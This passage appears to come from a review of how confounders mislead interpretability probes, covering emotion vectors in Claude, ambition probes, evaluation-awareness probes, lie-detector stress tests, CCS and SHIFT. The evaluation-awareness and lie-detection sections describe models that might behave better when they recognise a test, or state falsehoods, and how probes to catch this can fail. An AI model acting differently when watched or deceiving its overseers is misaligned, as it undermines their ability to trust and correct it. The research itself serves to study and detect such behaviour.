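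Some of these differences are part of the concept. The researchers define ambition as involving a goal, so a text that states one is a fair example. A target number and a deadline are only common ways of stating a goal. To test whether the probe relies on these details, a researcher could write a small extra set of more closely matched pairs, such as "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I happened to reach a million followers this year".

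The probe results suggest that ambition can be detected largely from vocabulary. In Llama-3-8B, probes on the last token's activation detected ambition with 81% accuracy at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Abdelwahab and colleagues also averaged the token vectors that enter the first layer. A probe trained on this average, which contains no word order or context, scored 87%. Guessing would score 50%, so the words alone account for 37 of the 42 points that the layer-32 probe gains over chance. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 50%, but this control, which a later section covers, would give the same result if the probe were detecting deadlines rather than ambition.

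The researchers use longer texts to argue that the model does more than treat text as a bag of words. They generated 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which only the 11th and 22nd sentences convey ambition. At layer 13, the output of the last-token probe rose above 0.5 in those sentences and fell afterwards. A probe applied to the running average of all activations so far showed no such pattern.

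This comparison is weaker than it looks. By the end of the 11th sentence, that sentence makes up only about an eleventh of the running average. Its effect would be diluted even if its words were enough to identify ambition. The average was also taken over layer-13 activations, which already contain context. A fairer test would average the initial token vectors within each sentence separately.

Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only samples of the texts to see whether they followed the frames, and that subtler patterns may still reveal the labels. They also note that one model wrote all their training and test texts with the same prompts, so the test accuracy may overstate how well the probes work on other texts.

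### Stories about 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used a crossed design instead of pairs to look for directions that represent emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Claude write 12 short stories for every combination of 171 emotion words and 100 topics, for a total of 205,200 stories. They instructed Claude to convey each emotion without using its name or direct synonyms.

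Every emotion occurs equally often with every topic, so the assigned topic can't predict the emotion, but the events in the story still can. For example, a story about a job interview may end in an offer if the character is proud and in an eviction notice if the character is desperate.

To turn the stories into one vector per emotion, Sofroniew and colleagues first averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards. Earlier tokens may come before any sign of the emotion. Averaging over many positions prevents the result from depending on one token, such as a final full stop.

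They then averaged over all the stories for an emotion and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short English fiction, and whatever the emotions have in common, such as a character feeling something strongly. The "sad" vector therefore represents sadness relative to the average emotion on the list, so a list with more cheerful words would give a different vector.

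Some of the resulting vectors still responded to properties unrelated to emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components, or main directions of variation. They took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each emotion vector:

v′ = v − Σₖ (v · pₖ) pₖ

where v is the emotion vector and each pₖ is a neutral component of length 1. If v is (3, 4) and neutral text varies mainly along the first axis, the result is (0, 4).

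This step can remove the effects of format or subject matter, because those vary in neutral text too. It can't remove a confounder that occurs only in emotional text. For example, if Claude gives most frightened characters a racing heart, that association will remain in the "afraid" vector because the neutral transcripts will contain few racing hearts. The step could also remove part of the emotion itself, if that part lies along a neutral component. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step reduced fluctuations from token to token, but that their qualitative findings were the same without it.

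They found that the vectors generally responded most strongly to the parts of a story that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. They conclude that the vectors mainly represent emotion but are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

In a separate test, Sofroniew and colleagues used templates such as "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", where X ranged from safe to dangerous doses. They found that the vectors' activations just before the model's reply changed with the dose. The words were nearly constant, so an association between "pain" and fear could not explain the change. From this template alone, researchers can't tell whether the activations depend on the danger or on the size of the number. Adding templates in which a larger number is good news can separate the two.

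The researchers also tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and calculated a preference rating for each. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the vectors influence Claude's choices, but the experiment doesn't rule out confounders. A vector that mixes hostility with other properties of hostile stories could also lower the ratings.

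### How much word associations can explain

A story written under a ban on the word "desperate" can still contain the words that usually accompany it. A desperate character may face arrest, lose his job and watch his wife leave, and a reader who saw only a jumbled list of the story's words might still guess the emotion. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much can be inferred from such a list.

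Barenholtz used static word vectors, which earlier methods computed from the words that tend to occur near each other in large text collections. Each word has one vector, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". He represented each story by the average of its word vectors, which gives a text-only baseline without word order or context.

Anthropic did not release its stories, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication, in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions and 100 topics using the same prompt as Anthropic. Filtering removed 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, nearly all because they named an emotion, and left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues. He kept 25 topics, with 188 stories, for testing.

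Barenholtz built two kinds of direction from the static vectors. To get the story direction for sadness, he averaged the vectors for the sad stories, subtracted the average for the other emotions' stories and removed neutral components, as Sofroniew and colleagues had done with activations. The word direction for sadness was the vector for "sad" minus the mean of the vectors for the other 11 emotion words, with the same neutral components removed.

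| Direction, from static word vectors | AUC | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Story direction | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
| Word direction | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

Across three sets of word vectors, the story direction's AUC was 0.07 to 0.09 higher than that of the direction from the emotion's name, with 95% intervals that together run from 0.04 to 0.13. This gap measures how much the stories add to the name. It does not measure a language model's advantage over word vectors, because neither direction comes from a language model's activations.

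The result undermines one argument that Claude has emotion concepts. If averaged word vectors can separate stories that never name the emotion, including stories on new topics, then a model's success on such stories doesn't show that it represents anything beyond word associations. Barenholtz found the same with Reddit comments, whose writers hadn't been told to avoid emotion words. The comments were labelled with 27 emotions, and the AUC was 0.79 to 0.82. It fell by only about 0.01 when he removed every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym.

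But as Barenholtz himself says, the result doesn't show that Claude lacks emotion concepts. He did not examine Claude's activations, and he tested 12 emotions on stories by a different and much smaller model, whose stories may be more stereotyped. His method can't reproduce the dose result, because averaged word vectors hardly change when only a number does, and it has no bearing on the experiments that changed Claude's preferences. Running Qwen2.5-7B on the same 188 test stories would show how much better activations do on them, which his method doesn't measure.

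Barenholtz could make a more direct comparison for sentences about pain, using another study's original texts and its results for 25 language models. Static vectors separated pain from control sentences with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88. The models' activations reached 0.91 to 1.00, partly because those figures came from the best of many layers. Static vectors did much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences, at 0.66 to 0.71, although the other study reports that all 25 models could do it. A dataset therefore tests more than vocabulary when its negative examples are as intense as its positive ones.

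### Another model, the same writer

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the emotion study on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories from the same prompt. He kept Claude as the writer because, if each model had written its own stories, a difference between the results could have come from the stories or from how the models represent them.

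Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. He then compared the main directions of variation among the 171 vectors with human ratings of 45 emotion words. The first direction correlated with valence at 0.72 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. The 95% interval for the Gemma figure runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference could be chance. The second direction correlated with arousal, which distinguishes agitated states such as fury from quiet ones such as serenity, at 0.67 in Gemma and 0.66 in Claude. Hollowell counts only valence as replicated, because the arousal result depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers.

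He also applied the whole procedure to Gemma's initial token vectors, before any layer runs. Barenholtz's emotion test lacks this comparison, which uses the same stories and method with and without the network's computation.

| Measure | Initial token vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |
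| Similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.916 | 0.977 |

Vocabulary largely determines which emotions resemble each other, and it also explains much of the valence result. Arousal seems to depend more on the network. But the arousal figure covers only the second component, and Hollowell found that before layer 27 arousal aligned best with the first or third. Some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.67 may therefore reflect a change in which component aligns best with arousal.

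The wording of the stories may have affected the vectors. Hollowell ran the vectors on 47,274 other documents and looked at the 20 passages that activated each one most. For 16 vectors related to fear, the 320 entries contained only 72 different peaks. He describes the group as behaving like a single "racing-heart detector" at these highest activations. This could come from how Claude writes about fear or from a real overlap between fear, fright and terror. Stories by another writer would help to distinguish the two explanations.

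The strongest token for each vector was often uninformative. For 52.6% of the 171 vectors, it was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers came from placeholders that had replaced people's names. Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time, so this is partly a general property of extreme activations in these documents. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so researchers should read the passage as well as the highlighted token to learn what a vector represents.

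### The writer as a variable

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, varied the writer. They had two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. They then extracted emotion vectors from both models on both sets, which gives a crossed design of writer and model under study. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

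| Model under study | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result holds whichever of the two models wrote the stories. The arousal correlation changes by 0.20 to 0.28 when a different model writes the stories, but by only 0.04 when a different model processes them. Testing Apertus only on its own stories would have suggested that it barely represents arousal.

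Apertus also does better on Gemma's stories, so a model's familiarity with its own writing can't explain the gap. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma varies the intensity and bodily signs of emotion more, but they did not analyse the texts to check. They had only one set of stories from each model, with nine stories per emotion instead of the 1,200 in the original study. Generating a second set from each model would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

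The models also differed in the layers where valence appeared. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it peaked before the middle and, on Apertus's stories, fell close to zero soon afterwards. A layer that works well for one model is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use in another.

For film reviews, the same design would have two models each write both positive and negative reviews, so that the writer doesn't predict the sentiment. The researcher would fit a direction on one model's reviews and test it on the other's. A large drop would suggest that the direction includes the first model's habits, though she should first fit and test a direction within the second set to check that it isn't just harder. Models trained on similar web text may also share habits, which this test wouldn't reveal. Van der Ben and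 colleagues therefore recommend texts that no model wrote as a stronger control. A few hundred reviews by people would be enough for a first test.

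## Separating a behaviour from what usually accompanies it

Positive and negative film reviews are easy to match on length because short praise and long complaints are both common. Other properties are harder to separate. Questions written to test a language model usually look like exam questions, and false statements are usually less probable as text than true ones. To find out which property in each pair a probe detects, the researcher needs test data in which one occurs without the other.

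One option is the crossed design described earlier, which contains every combination of target and confounder. Another is an anti-correlated set, with only the combinations that break the usual pattern, such as short positive reviews and long negative ones. Let T be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, let C be 1 for a long review and −1 for a short one, and let a probe's score be aT + bC. If every long review in the training data was positive, any probe with positive a and b ranks that data perfectly. The table gives the AUC of several probes on each set.

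| Probe | Confounded set | Crossed set | Anti-correlated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mostly length (a = 1, b = 2) | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Length only (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Random scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The crossed results are ambiguous because a noisy sentiment probe could also score 0.75, and a probe that detects nothing scores 0.5, just like one that detects only length. On the anti-correlated set, a probe that relies mainly on length scores far below chance, which a noisy sentiment probe or one that detects nothing would not do. But a high score doesn't rule out an influence from length, because a probe with a = 2 and b = 1 scores 1 on all three sets.

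An anti-correlated set can also mislead when used alone. All its positive reviews are short, so a probe that responds to shortness would score 1 on it. The researcher therefore also needs the probe's score on the usual combinations. A crossed design contains both the usual and the reversed combinations, so reporting each cell separately gives the same information.

### Being tested or looking like a test

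A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better in tests than with real users. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. Several studies have looked for it by training probes to separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, which people send in ordinary use. The evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks and have a rigid format, while the deployment prompts are conversational.

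In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova used evaluation and deployment prompts in both benchmark format and free text. The usual evaluation prompts were benchmark questions on general knowledge, science and arithmetic, and the usual deployment prompts were first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. She used opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue, as free-text evaluation prompts. To get deployment prompts in benchmark format, she had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrite ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, leaving out messages that suited neither format.

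She trained two probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary one using only the two usual cells and another using all four. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Context | Format | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation | Free text | 0.0% | 100.0% |
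| Deployment | Free text | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe learned to detect the format. It is almost perfect on the usual combinations and wrong on about 97% of the others. Its average accuracy over the four cells is 51%, so the average alone would make it look as if it had learned nothing.

Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched it in the ordinary probe's training data. Before matching, the median benchmark prompt was 248 characters long and the median user message was 113. She sorted the 1,076 benchmark prompts by length into 30 percentile bins of about 36 each, then drew the same number of user messages from each bin. The bins for the longest prompts span a wider range of lengths, so the match is loosest there. She also matched length in characters rather than tokens.

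The other two cells were not matched in this way. The rewritten messages were slightly longer than the benchmark prompts, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

Tone doesn't explain the result either. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the user messages in academic language but kept them as free text, the ordinary probe classified almost none as evaluations.

The rewriting mistakenly included an answer in some of the multiple-choice versions, for instance in a filled-in "Answer:" field. The ordinary probe classified only 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as evaluations before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94% to 95% afterwards. One plausible reason is that the probe reads the last token, where a leaked answer would replace the usual ending of a benchmark question. A researcher who had not read the rewrites would have underestimated the effect of format.

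### Context or source

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells learned the difference between evaluation and deployment. But context still coincides with source in her data, since both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and both evaluation cells come from published test collections. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the topics ShareGPT users ask about, because a rewritten message keeps its subject.

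Each format also contains its own clues. Among the benchmark-style prompts, DeepSeek-V3 wrote only the deployment ones. Among the free texts, MuTual prompts are lines from conversations between people, while ShareGPT prompts are requests to a chatbot.

Splitting the data into training and test sets can make this worse. Each rewritten message has a free-text original, so both versions should be on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe can do well on a test prompt because it was trained on the same request in the other format.

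Devbunova also tried both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. Neither probe classified any of them as an evaluation. One would expect this if the second probe had learned to recognise particular collections, but it isn't conclusive, because these prompts imitate requests from real users and a reader might not recognise them as tests either.

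A stronger test would use new sources for every cell, such as deployment prompts from another collection of conversations. Putting the same question in both contexts would be better still. For example, a student may paste an exam question into a chatbot for homework help, and a developer may use the same question in a test. No probe can separate identical prompts, so the researcher has to add the information that she thinks should reveal the context, such as a sentence about tomorrow's homework or a reference to a scoring script, and word it differently in the probe's training and test data. She also has to specify what evaluation awareness is supposed to respond to when format, subject and source no longer distinguish the two contexts.

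### Larger models on the crossed prompts

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave Devbunova's prompts to other models and asked the models themselves to judge which were evaluations. On ordinary conversation transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On the crossed prompts, the best of 32 runs reached 0.622. Gemma-2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama-3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491. Nayan and colleagues describe both results as below chance, but 0.508 is slightly above it, and a judge that used only format would score about 0.5 on a balanced crossed set. The results for separate cells support the explanation that the two models relied on format. Both were right on over 90% of the evaluation prompts in benchmark format and on almost none of the deployment prompts in the same format.

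Gemma-3 1B scored highest on the crossed prompts, although models of that size were near chance on the ordinary, confounded transcripts. It may have picked up on a difference between the sources instead of recognising evaluations. Across models, scores on the confounded transcripts did not predict scores on the crossed prompts (rank correlation −0.18).

One of Gemma-3 1B's sparse autoencoder features illustrates the source problem. The feature had an average activation of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions but 1.5 to 1.7 on user messages rewritten in benchmark format, so it doesn't simply detect the format. It averaged 0.04 on the MuTual lines, so it doesn't detect evaluation in general. A feature that responds to text from those particular benchmarks would produce this pattern.

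Nayan and colleagues argue that a format-independent representation nevertheless exists. They trained a probe on a different set of evaluation and deployment questions and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out ones. Gemma-2 9B's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as little as 33.8% on the rewrites, while the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or higher. But the rewrites printed in the paper add the same opening or closing instructions to every question, so any difference in source or wording between the two classes remains. The experiment therefore shows that the probe tolerates added text, but not that it is independent of the original differences between the classes.

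Their probes also did worse on the crossed prompts. For ten Gemma models, the AUC at the best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752, while the average over all layers ranged from 0.459 to 0.601. The best-layer figures are probably too high, since each is the highest from 25 or more layers.

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) report that larger models rely less on format. They asked six models with one to about 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B then sorted the explanations into categories. In Gemma 3, the share of explanations based on format or artificial-looking details, such as a city called "Exampleville", fell from 96% at one billion parameters to 66% at 12 billion. The share that inferred the purpose of the prompt or recognised a known benchmark rose from 1.5% to 32.5%.

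Between the 4-billion- and 12-billion-parameter models, the share of explanations based on artificial details fell from 58.5% to 32.5%, while the share based on format fell only from 35.5% to 33.5%, so most of that change did not involve format. In the largest Gemma model, almost half of the explanations that the study treats as deeper reasoning were based on recognising a benchmark, which is closer to recognising a source than to understanding a context.

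The method is also limited because, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer. Half of their prompts also contrasted benchmark arithmetic problems with real user conversations, so format and context varied together. If larger models used context, they should do better on prompts where the two conflict. The results Nayan and colleagues list for these crossed prompts show no such trend. Gemma-3 1B scored 0.622, Qwen3 4B 0.541 to 0.554, and Qwen3 8B 0.459.

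Matched pairs can still contain a simple confounder. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, Singh and Chaudhary used questions such as "Do you know that you're undergoing an LLM benchmark test?", followed by the answer options "Yes" and "No". The letter assigned to each option varies, but "Yes" is the answer that indicates evaluation in all three examples they print. The direction could therefore represent the answer "Yes" rather than evaluation awareness.

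### Truth and its companions

Truth and lying usually come with more accompanying properties, and a probe may detect one of those instead. Early work by Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simple statements about where cities are and what Spanish words mean, such as the true statement "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and the false statement "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". A probe could separate the city statements by detecting whether the city and country usually occur together in text, rather than whether the statement is true.

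In the negated statements, truth is anti-correlated with familiar pairings of city and country. "The city of Krasnodar is not in South Africa" is true, although Krasnodar and South Africa are not a familiar pairing. A probe that detects only familiar pairings would therefore be right on the affirmative statements and wrong on the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probability of the text could explain their results.

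*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski and colleagues, 2026) shows why the probability of the text needs checking. The researchers had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer as an assistant. The honest answer was the more probable text in 83% of the pairs checked.

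The instructions also predicted the label, because every honest answer came after the assistant instructions and every false one came after role instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the same role instructions. In that setting, the true answer disobeys the instructions and is usually the less probable one.

They then built three sets to test these explanations separately, each pairing a true answer with a false one.

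To separate truth from likelihood, the prompt contains a quiz game that awards a point for each false answer. After 16 rounds, nearly all of them answered falsely, the false answer to the next question was more probable than the true one in every pair.

For persona belief, the instructions describe a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13 and rejects 42. They allow an answer that disagrees with her. Both numbers appear in the prompt, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which number is new.

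For instruction compliance, one prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it. Other prompts require round brackets, so neither kind of bracket always appears with the true answer.

The table gives the AUC for six of the ten probes tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Values above 0.5 mean the probe tended to rank true answers above false ones.

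| Training data of the probe | Own instructions | Same role | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| 129,776 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
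| One question, "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced false answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Compliance reversed the ranking for almost every earlier probe. For the probe trained on statements, one possible reason is that its training prompts said "Please state a fact", so only true statements fulfilled the request. That can't be the whole explanation, because a version trained without the request scored 0.070.

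The probe based on "Are you being deceptive?" shows why an anti-correlated score shouldn't be interpreted alone. It scored 0.956 on compliance, which would look excellent by itself, but only 0.196 on the original answers, so it seems to favour answers that disobey.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained the probe in the last row on the statements used for the first row's probe, plus questions with instructions to give the false answer. For "Does oxygen have the symbol O?", the instructions might say to answer "No" whatever the question. The training data contains both answers and labels "Yes" as true, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood. The added questions covered no new subject matter, but they raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the same-role score from 0.885 to 0.975.

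The perfect scores on the confounder sets are expected, as the researchers say, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The same-role result is better evidence, since the role-play questions did not appear in training. To check whether probes do badly on those questions only because the model would not have written the true answer in that role, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant instructions, where the false answer is the unnatural one. The average AUC was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the role instructions, so unnatural text alone doesn't explain the drop.

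The same training data can also produce different confounding in different models. The probe trained on 129,776 replies scored 0.032 on compliance in Llama 3.3, 0.989 in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests with scores of at least 0.99 but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instructions, so at least one more confounder probably remains.

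### Methods that use no labels

Some methods look for truth without labels, and crossing protects them much less than it protects a probe trained with labels.

One is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each claim, the researcher records one activation with "Yes" appended and one with "No" appended, and subtracts each group's average so that the added word itself doesn't separate them. The method then looks for a probe whose two outputs, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

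loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the outputs to add up to 1, and the second requires one of them to be close to 0. A probe for truth outputs 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, so its loss is zero. If the prompt mentions a professor's opinion, the same is true of a probe for whether the professor would agree. The loss therefore doesn't favour the truth probe, even if the professor is right exactly half of the time.

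Farquhar and colleagues (2023) added distractors to prompts, such as a character's opinion or irrelevant words, and found that CCS could label statements by the distractor instead of by whether they were correct.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more methods and more natural distractors. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to arithmetic problems, one correct and one incorrect, and added a feature to one solution chosen at random. Depending on the version, the feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with the solution, unusual punctuation, or a different tense. The professor's opinion reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation change and within 2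 points with the tense change.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model, meaning that the model's activations represent the opinion more strongly. But they infer this salience from the same fall in accuracy it is meant to explain. Measuring how far each added feature moves the activations would test the explanation independently.

The same problem occurred with real text. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, factual correctness is unrelated to political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's politics better than they matched the facts.

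The same could happen with film reviews if a researcher used PCA, which picks the direction of greatest variance. Suppose that positive and negative reviews lie 4 units apart in activation space, while long and short ones lie 6 units apart in a perpendicular direction. In a balanced crossed set, sentiment contributes a variance of 2² = 4 and length 3² = 9, so the first component represents length. Tigges and colleagues could use PCA on their toy reviews because the single template left little besides sentiment to vary. For methods without labels, holding a strong confounder constant is therefore safer than crossing it with the behaviour.

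Canavan and colleagues also describe a confounder in one of their datasets, which contains safe and malicious sequences of computer commands. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognised only the weaker model's commands would have an AUC of 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79. Most methods in the study scored no higher than 0.75 when almost all the training examples were safe, so a better score on this dataset wouldn't necessarily mean better detection of malicious commands.

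### Removing a companion by hand

Sometimes a researcher can't obtain the missing combinations. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) considers the worst case, in which an unintended property predicts the label perfectly. Its example is a classifier that predicts from a biography whether the person is a professor or a nurse, trained on data in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. Resampling can't separate gender from profession there, because the data contains no female professors or male nurses.

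Their method, SHIFT, changes the classifier instead of the data. Sparse autoencoders first rewrite the language model's activations as a sum of features plus an error term:

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. The next step is to find the features that affect the classifier's decision. Setting each feature to zero and running the model again would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effect by multiplying the feature's change by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with the feature. If a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, removing it should change the output by about −4 × 0.5 = −2. For greater accuracy, they average the gradient over ten points between the two activation values.

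A person then examines the features with the largest effects, looking at the texts that activate each one and the outputs it promotes. The person sets a feature to zero if it seems irrelevant to profession, such as one that responds to "she" and "her", but keeps one that responds to operating theatres. Marks and colleagues report that this improves how the classifier generalises, although the person never sees an example that departs from the usual pairing of gender and profession.

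The method is practical only if the list of features is short enough to read. In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, Marks and colleagues found that about 100 features and error terms explained most of the performance on a grammar task, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. In Gemma-2 2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison favours the features somewhat, because each error term can contain much more information than a neuron.

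SHIFT also requires features that a person can interpret and assign to either the behaviour or what accompanies it. Nayan and colleagues found no feature in Gemma-3 1B with a cosine similarity above 0.20 to the direction of their evaluation probe. Many of the strongest candidates responded to digits, capital letters or other formatting, so removing a few features by hand would probably have left most of the probe's signal. Even in the biographies, a feature for maternity care could carry information about both profession and gender, and no rule determines whether to remove it.

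The researcher still needs examples from the empty cells to check the result, but far fewer than for training. With 100 biographies of male nurses and 100 of female professors, the standard error of the accuracy in each group is at most 5 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a classifier that uses profession from one that still uses gender, because the second would misclassify most of these people.

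## Synthetic training data for models built from scratch

SHIFT repairs a classifier that has already been trained on confounded data. Researchers who write the whole training set can avoid the confounding, because they decide which properties occur together. They also know the rule that produced every example, so they can compare it with the mechanism they find in the trained model. They can't check a proposed sentiment circuit in GPT-2 this way, because no such rule produced its training data.

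### Every pair of numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, with 0 following 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. The input is "a b =", and the model must output the sum. The training set was a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, or about 3,830, and the test set was the rest.

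Each number occurs in about 34 training pairs in each position, so the held-out pairs are new combinations of familiar numbers. A model that had only memorized the training answers would have to guess the held-out ones. If it also ignored the order of the two numbers, it could get about 30% of them right, because 20 + 100 may be in the training set when 100 + 20 is not. A model that scores well above 30% must therefore be doing something other than recalling memorized answers.

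The main model had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on the held-out pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the trained model adds. It first converts each number into an angle, wa or wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles using

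cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. For each possible answer c, the output layer then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores cos(2π × 14 × 8 / 113) = 0.998. The model therefore adds up the results for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

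Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the model's logits. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple functions of a single frequency left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the model's loss, a measure of error that falls as the right answer becomes more probable. Keeping only the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components slightly hurt the model's predictions.

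Nanda and colleagues could compute the logits for all 12,769 inputs, which cover every pairing of a first and second number. Their results therefore have no sampling error, and there are no untested inputs on which the model might behave differently. A random sample would support a weaker claim, because a model that made no errors on 1,000 pairs could still have a true error rate of about 0.3%. That is 38 of the 12,769 pairs, and all 38 might involve the same number. Nobody can list every possible film review, so a claim about sentiment depends on how the researcher chose the sample.

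Testing a model on every input shows what it outputs, but different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which transformers learned modular addition by one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. A researcher who knows the rule behind the data therefore still has to find out which algorithm the model uses. Models with built-in circuits, which a later section covers, remove this uncertainty.

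Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could track how the mechanism developed. They removed the frequencies from the logits at different points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. Removing them should barely affect a model that relies on stored answers. The loss measured this way began to rise after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on held-out pairs stayed low until after about 9,400. The mechanism had therefore been forming for thousands of passes before that accuracy improved.

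The delay also depended on the size of the dataset and on regularisation. With enough training pairs, the losses on training and held-out pairs fell together. The model did not generalise on this task without some form of regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights.

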